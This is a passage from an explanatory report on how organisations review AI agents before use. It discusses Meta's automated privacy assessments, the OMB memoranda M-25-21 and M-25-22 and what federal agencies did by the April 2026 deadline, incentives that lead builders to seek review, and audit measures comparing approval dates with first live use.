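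An instant answer removes most of the builder's reason to skip review. But the review relies on the product team to supply the facts and confirm its own compliance. A former employee told NPR that engineers "are not privacy experts", so a team could miss a risk without trying to hide anything. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) argues that AI is unsuited to the task and that regulators should hold companies like Meta accountable.

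Random spot checks would catch few of the serious risks that automated assessments miss. Suppose a company automates 900 assessments a month and 18 of them (2%) miss a serious risk. If people recheck a random 5%, they will look at 45 assessments and find about one of the 18. Checking the team's questionnaire answers against facts the team does not supply, such as which databases the product can read, would work better. If the two do not match, a person should review the product.

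### The US federal memoranda

On April 3, 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI in federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, including agents they build themselves. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers only AI that agencies acquire. Neither applies to national security systems.

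| | M-25-21 (use) | M-25-22 (purchasing) |
|---|---|---|
| New systems | An impact assessment before the agency deploys any high-impact AI | Applies to contracts from solicitations issued from September 30, 2025 |
| Systems already running | By April 3, 2026, meet the minimum practices or stop using the system | Applies only when the agency renews or extends the contract |
| Main exceptions | Certified pilots and waivers | Common commercial products with built-in AI, and AI that a contractor happens to use |

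AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agent that decides benefit claims would probably qualify, even if a person oversees it. Before deploying it, the agency must test it and assess its purpose, data and possible effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop it must then check the assessment for gaps and comment on them. The official who accepts the risk must see those comments and sign.

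The independent reviewer can therefore object, but the official decides. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the program's results. That person understands the work but, like the retailer's head of support, may also be eager to launch.

Each agency's chief AI officer has a similar conflict. OMB expects the officer to promote AI but also lets them exempt pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices. The officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. A pilot may handle real claims without an impact assessment, so the officer's certification may be the only review before use.

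M-25-22 moves some of the review into the purchasing process. A team that includes specialists in areas such as security and privacy lists the risks, and the agency judges early on whether the product is likely to have high-impact uses. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers can struggle to work out when during a purchase to assess risk. If staff build an agent on a platform the agency already has, M-25-22 may not apply until the platform's contract comes up for renewal.

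### What agencies did by the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had responded to the April 2026 deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped any use that did not meet the standards. The duty to stop uses that fall short seems to have had some effect.

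NASA said its one high-impact AI use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not published updated inventories and did not reply to FedScoop.

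Some systems stayed in use but were no longer classified as high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified two tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of them Copilot Studio. This may well have been correct, because a platform doesn't make decisions about people's rights, but the agency still has to classify each agent that staff build on it.

Even complete records would not prove that review came before use. If the Department of Veterans Affairs deployed a system in 2023 and assessed it in early 2026, it met the deadline but reviewed the system after putting it into use. Some agencies may have started their reviews sooner, since the previous administration issued similar requirements in March 2024.

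Few agencies had used waivers by the deadline, but exceptions may become more important. In August, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported guidance from the government's personnel office that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra scrutiny. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including those on prohibited uses.

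### What gives a reviewer power

| | Banks since April 2026 | Meta under the FTC order | Agencies under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Reviewers need enough to stay objective | Weak where product teams verify their own compliance | The reviewer must not have helped develop the system |
| Control of access | Banks can limit a model's use | Teams must meet requirements before launch | The agency must switch off a noncompliant system itself |
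| Personal liability | None in the guidance | The chief executive certifies compliance | An official signs for the risk |
| Outside inspection | Bank examiners | The FTC and an independent assessor | OMB, and the public through inventories |
| Penalty | For unsafe or unlawful practices | For violating the order | Loss of the system |

A reviewer's independence achieves little by itself, because the official can sign the approval despite an accurate warning from the federal reviewer. A penalty has more force, but only if an inspection is likely to find the violation. Personal liability gives a senior person a reason to ask questions, although that person may not know about a script on one employee's laptop.

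Control of access is the only one of the five that does not require anyone to catch a violation. If the retailer's payment system refuses an agent without an approved identity, the builder has to wait, even if no auditor ever visits. But the people who control access may give in to pressure from a senior manager. Outside inspection is useful mainly because it gives them a reason to refuse.

### Incentives inside the company

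No FTC order covers the retailer's agents, so the retailer has to give builders its own reasons to ask for review. It can change what counts toward targets, budgets and promotions, how fast reviewers answer, and who pays for mistakes.

Under an adoption target like Amazon's, employees get the same reward for an unapproved agent as for an approved one. Amazon could count an agent toward the target only if reviewers approved it before its first live use. Managers would then have a reason to send agents to review, but also to press for quick approval, so reviewers' goals and pay should not depend on how many agents they approve.

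The refund agent's model costs only $60 a month, so the team's budget for running costs has little effect on its incentives. Staff time matters much more. The agent saves the support team about 200 hours a month, and the retailer could refuse to reassign any of those hours until the agent is approved. The head of support would then have less reason to launch early, and staff would still be available if reviewers refused the agent. The retailer should also pay for reviews centrally, because charging the team would make it more expensive to request one.

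Promotion is a slower and less precise incentive. If managers promote people for launching agents, builders will launch as many as they can, and the problems may appear after they have changed jobs. Managers could give credit for an agent only after it has run with approval for six months. They should also credit builders who withdraw bad agents, or builders will keep those agents running to protect their records.

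A promised review time directly reduces what the builder loses by asking. The promise has to be one that reviewers can keep, and an average is a poor guide. In the queue model for the retailer's reviewer, the chance that a request takes longer than *t* days is

*e^(−t/m)*

where *m* is the mean time to a decision. With a mean of 15 days, a promise to answer within 15 days would fail for about 37% of requests. To keep the promise 95% of the time, the mean has to fall to about 5 days. With 20 requests a month, that takes a capacity of 26 reviews instead of 22.

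Reviewers can technically meet a promised review deadline by stopping the clock whenever they ask the builder a question, or by rejecting difficult agents on the last day. The retailer should measure the total time from the first request to the final decision, including resubmissions.

Charging the owning team for incidents makes it account for the harm its agent causes others. Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $45,000 loss. If the support department has to cover that loss, it faces an expected cost of $900 a year that it could otherwise ignore. The charge should be higher if the team skipped review, but it should still apply after approval, or the team will treat approval as insurance.

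Charging departments for the losses their agents cause works badly for rare disasters, because a department can't lose more than its budget. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing a data breach that would cost a retailer $2 million. The expected cost to the retailer is $20,000, but for a department with a $100,000 budget it is only $1,000. Charges also tempt departments to hide incidents. A discount for prompt reporting would help, as would having the payments team check independently for wrong refunds.

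The retailer should start with the promised review time and the rule on reassigning staff, since neither depends on discovering a violation or an incident. Changing the adoption target costs almost nothing and removes a reward for skipping review. Incident charges are also useful for losses a team can afford, but an agent that could cause a $2 million breach needs review before use. These judgments come from reasoning about incentives, so the retailer would have to measure whether builders respond as expected.

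### Comparing approval dates with first use

An annual audit can provide that measurement. For every agent that ran during the year, including those the retailer has since retired, the auditor looks for two dates:

- *First live use* is the earliest record of the agent handling real data or acting on a real system. The auditor should take it from the logs of the ticket system, payment system or model gateway, because a builder may remember only the official launch.
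- *Approval* is when someone able to refuse the agent finished reviewing it, with the tools and access it had at first live use. The date on which the builder submitted the form does not count.

Suppose the auditor finds 120 agents:

| | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved before first live use | 48 | 40% |
| Approved afterward | 42 | 35% |
| Never approved | 30 | 25% |

The retailer could truthfully report that it has approved 75% of these agents, but it reviewed only 40% before use. If reviewers approved the remaining 30 agents next week, the approval rate would reach 100% and the prior-review rate would still be 40%.

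The prior-review rate can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with builders' behavior:

| What happens | Prior-review rate |
|---|---|
| Automated checks approve 80 new meeting summarizers before use | 128 of 200, or 64% |
| Teams delete the 30 unapproved agents, and the auditor counts only those still running | 48 of 90, or 53% |
| A better search finds 30 more agents that nobody approved | 48 of 150, or 32% |
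| Missing logs leave first use uncertain for 10 of the 48 | Between 32% and 40% |

A more thorough search for agents makes the company look worse, so managers who want a good result have a reason not to search. The auditor should publish the number of newly discovered agents beside the rate and give credit for finding them.

Reporting results for high-risk agents separately would keep the meeting summarizers' results from obscuring the refund agent's. Suppose 20 of the original 120 agents are high-risk and reviewers approved only six of those (30%) before use. Teams could raise the rate to six out of ten, or 60%, by moving ten of the other 14 to a lower tier. The auditor should therefore use the tier that each agent's actual permissions justify, and list every agent whose tier changed during the year.

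How long agents ran without approval also matters. If the 42 agents approved late ran for an average of 60 days first, that is 2,520 days of unreviewed use. If the 30 unapproved agents ran for an average of 200 days, they add another 6,000. Cutting the average delay for late approvals to ten days would remove 2,100 of these days without changing the 40%. This measure counts a day of summarizing notes the same as a day of paying refunds, so it too needs to be broken down by tier.

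Approval dates are easy to falsify if people type them in by hand, so the auditor should use the approval system's timestamp for the decision. An early date can also be misleading if the reviewers approved a vague proposal, so the auditor has to compare the tools they approved with the tools the agent used on its first day.

### Refusals and changes

Dates cannot show whether the reviewers examined anything. For that, the auditor can count how often they refused an agent or required a change. In the same invented company, reviewers decided on 98 agents:

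| Decision | Reviewed before use | Reviewed after first use |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 6 (11%) | 2 (5%) |
| Approved with changes | 15 (28%) | 4 (9%) |
| Approved unchanged | 33 (61%) | 38 (86%) |
| Total | 54 | 44 |

The six agents refused before use never ran, so they are not among the 120. The two refused after first use are among the 30 that never got approval.

Reviewers were about three times as likely to require changes to agents reviewed before use as to agents already in use. They may have found it hard to interfere with agents that people already depended on. But builders may have fixed faults in the running agents over several months of use, or a larger share of the agents reviewed after use began may have been simple. Comparing agents in the same risk tier would help separate these explanations.

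A low refusal rate is not necessarily bad, because if the retailer publishes clear rules, builders will drop or fix unacceptable ideas before they apply. Some builders will also withdraw a request when a reviewer hints at a refusal, so the auditor should count withdrawals. A high refusal rate may mean that reviewers are careful, that the rules are unclear, or that reviewers refuse everything once and approve it on the second attempt.

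Reviewers can raise the change rate by asking for trivial edits, such as a new sentence in the description. The auditor should therefore count only changes that affect what the agent can do, such as a lower refund limit or the removal of a tool. The auditor should also check the logs to confirm that nobody ran the refused agents, and record waivers in a separate row, because an agent that a senior manager exempted from review has permission to run but was never reviewed.

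If the retailer sets a target for any of these rates, reviewers will have a reason to make their decisions fit it. Using the rates to choose which cases to examine is safer. An auditor who sees that one reviewer approved 40 agents in a row without requesting changes can read ten of the files. Submitting a deliberately flawed application would test that reviewer more directly.

The auditor should not work for the builders or the reviewers. In the 2026 bank guidance, the Federal Reserve describes a similar role for internal audit, which evaluates whether a bank's checks are rigorous and effective but generally does not repeat them.

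An independent auditor still needs access to records. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to establish what access the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative, had to systems at six federal agencies. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the GAO could not determine the full extent of that access or whether the agencies had followed security rules, and that two agencies challenged its authority to investigate. The retailer can avoid this by giving its auditor permanent read access to the logs and the approval system, so that the auditor doesn't depend on the people under audit to hand over records.
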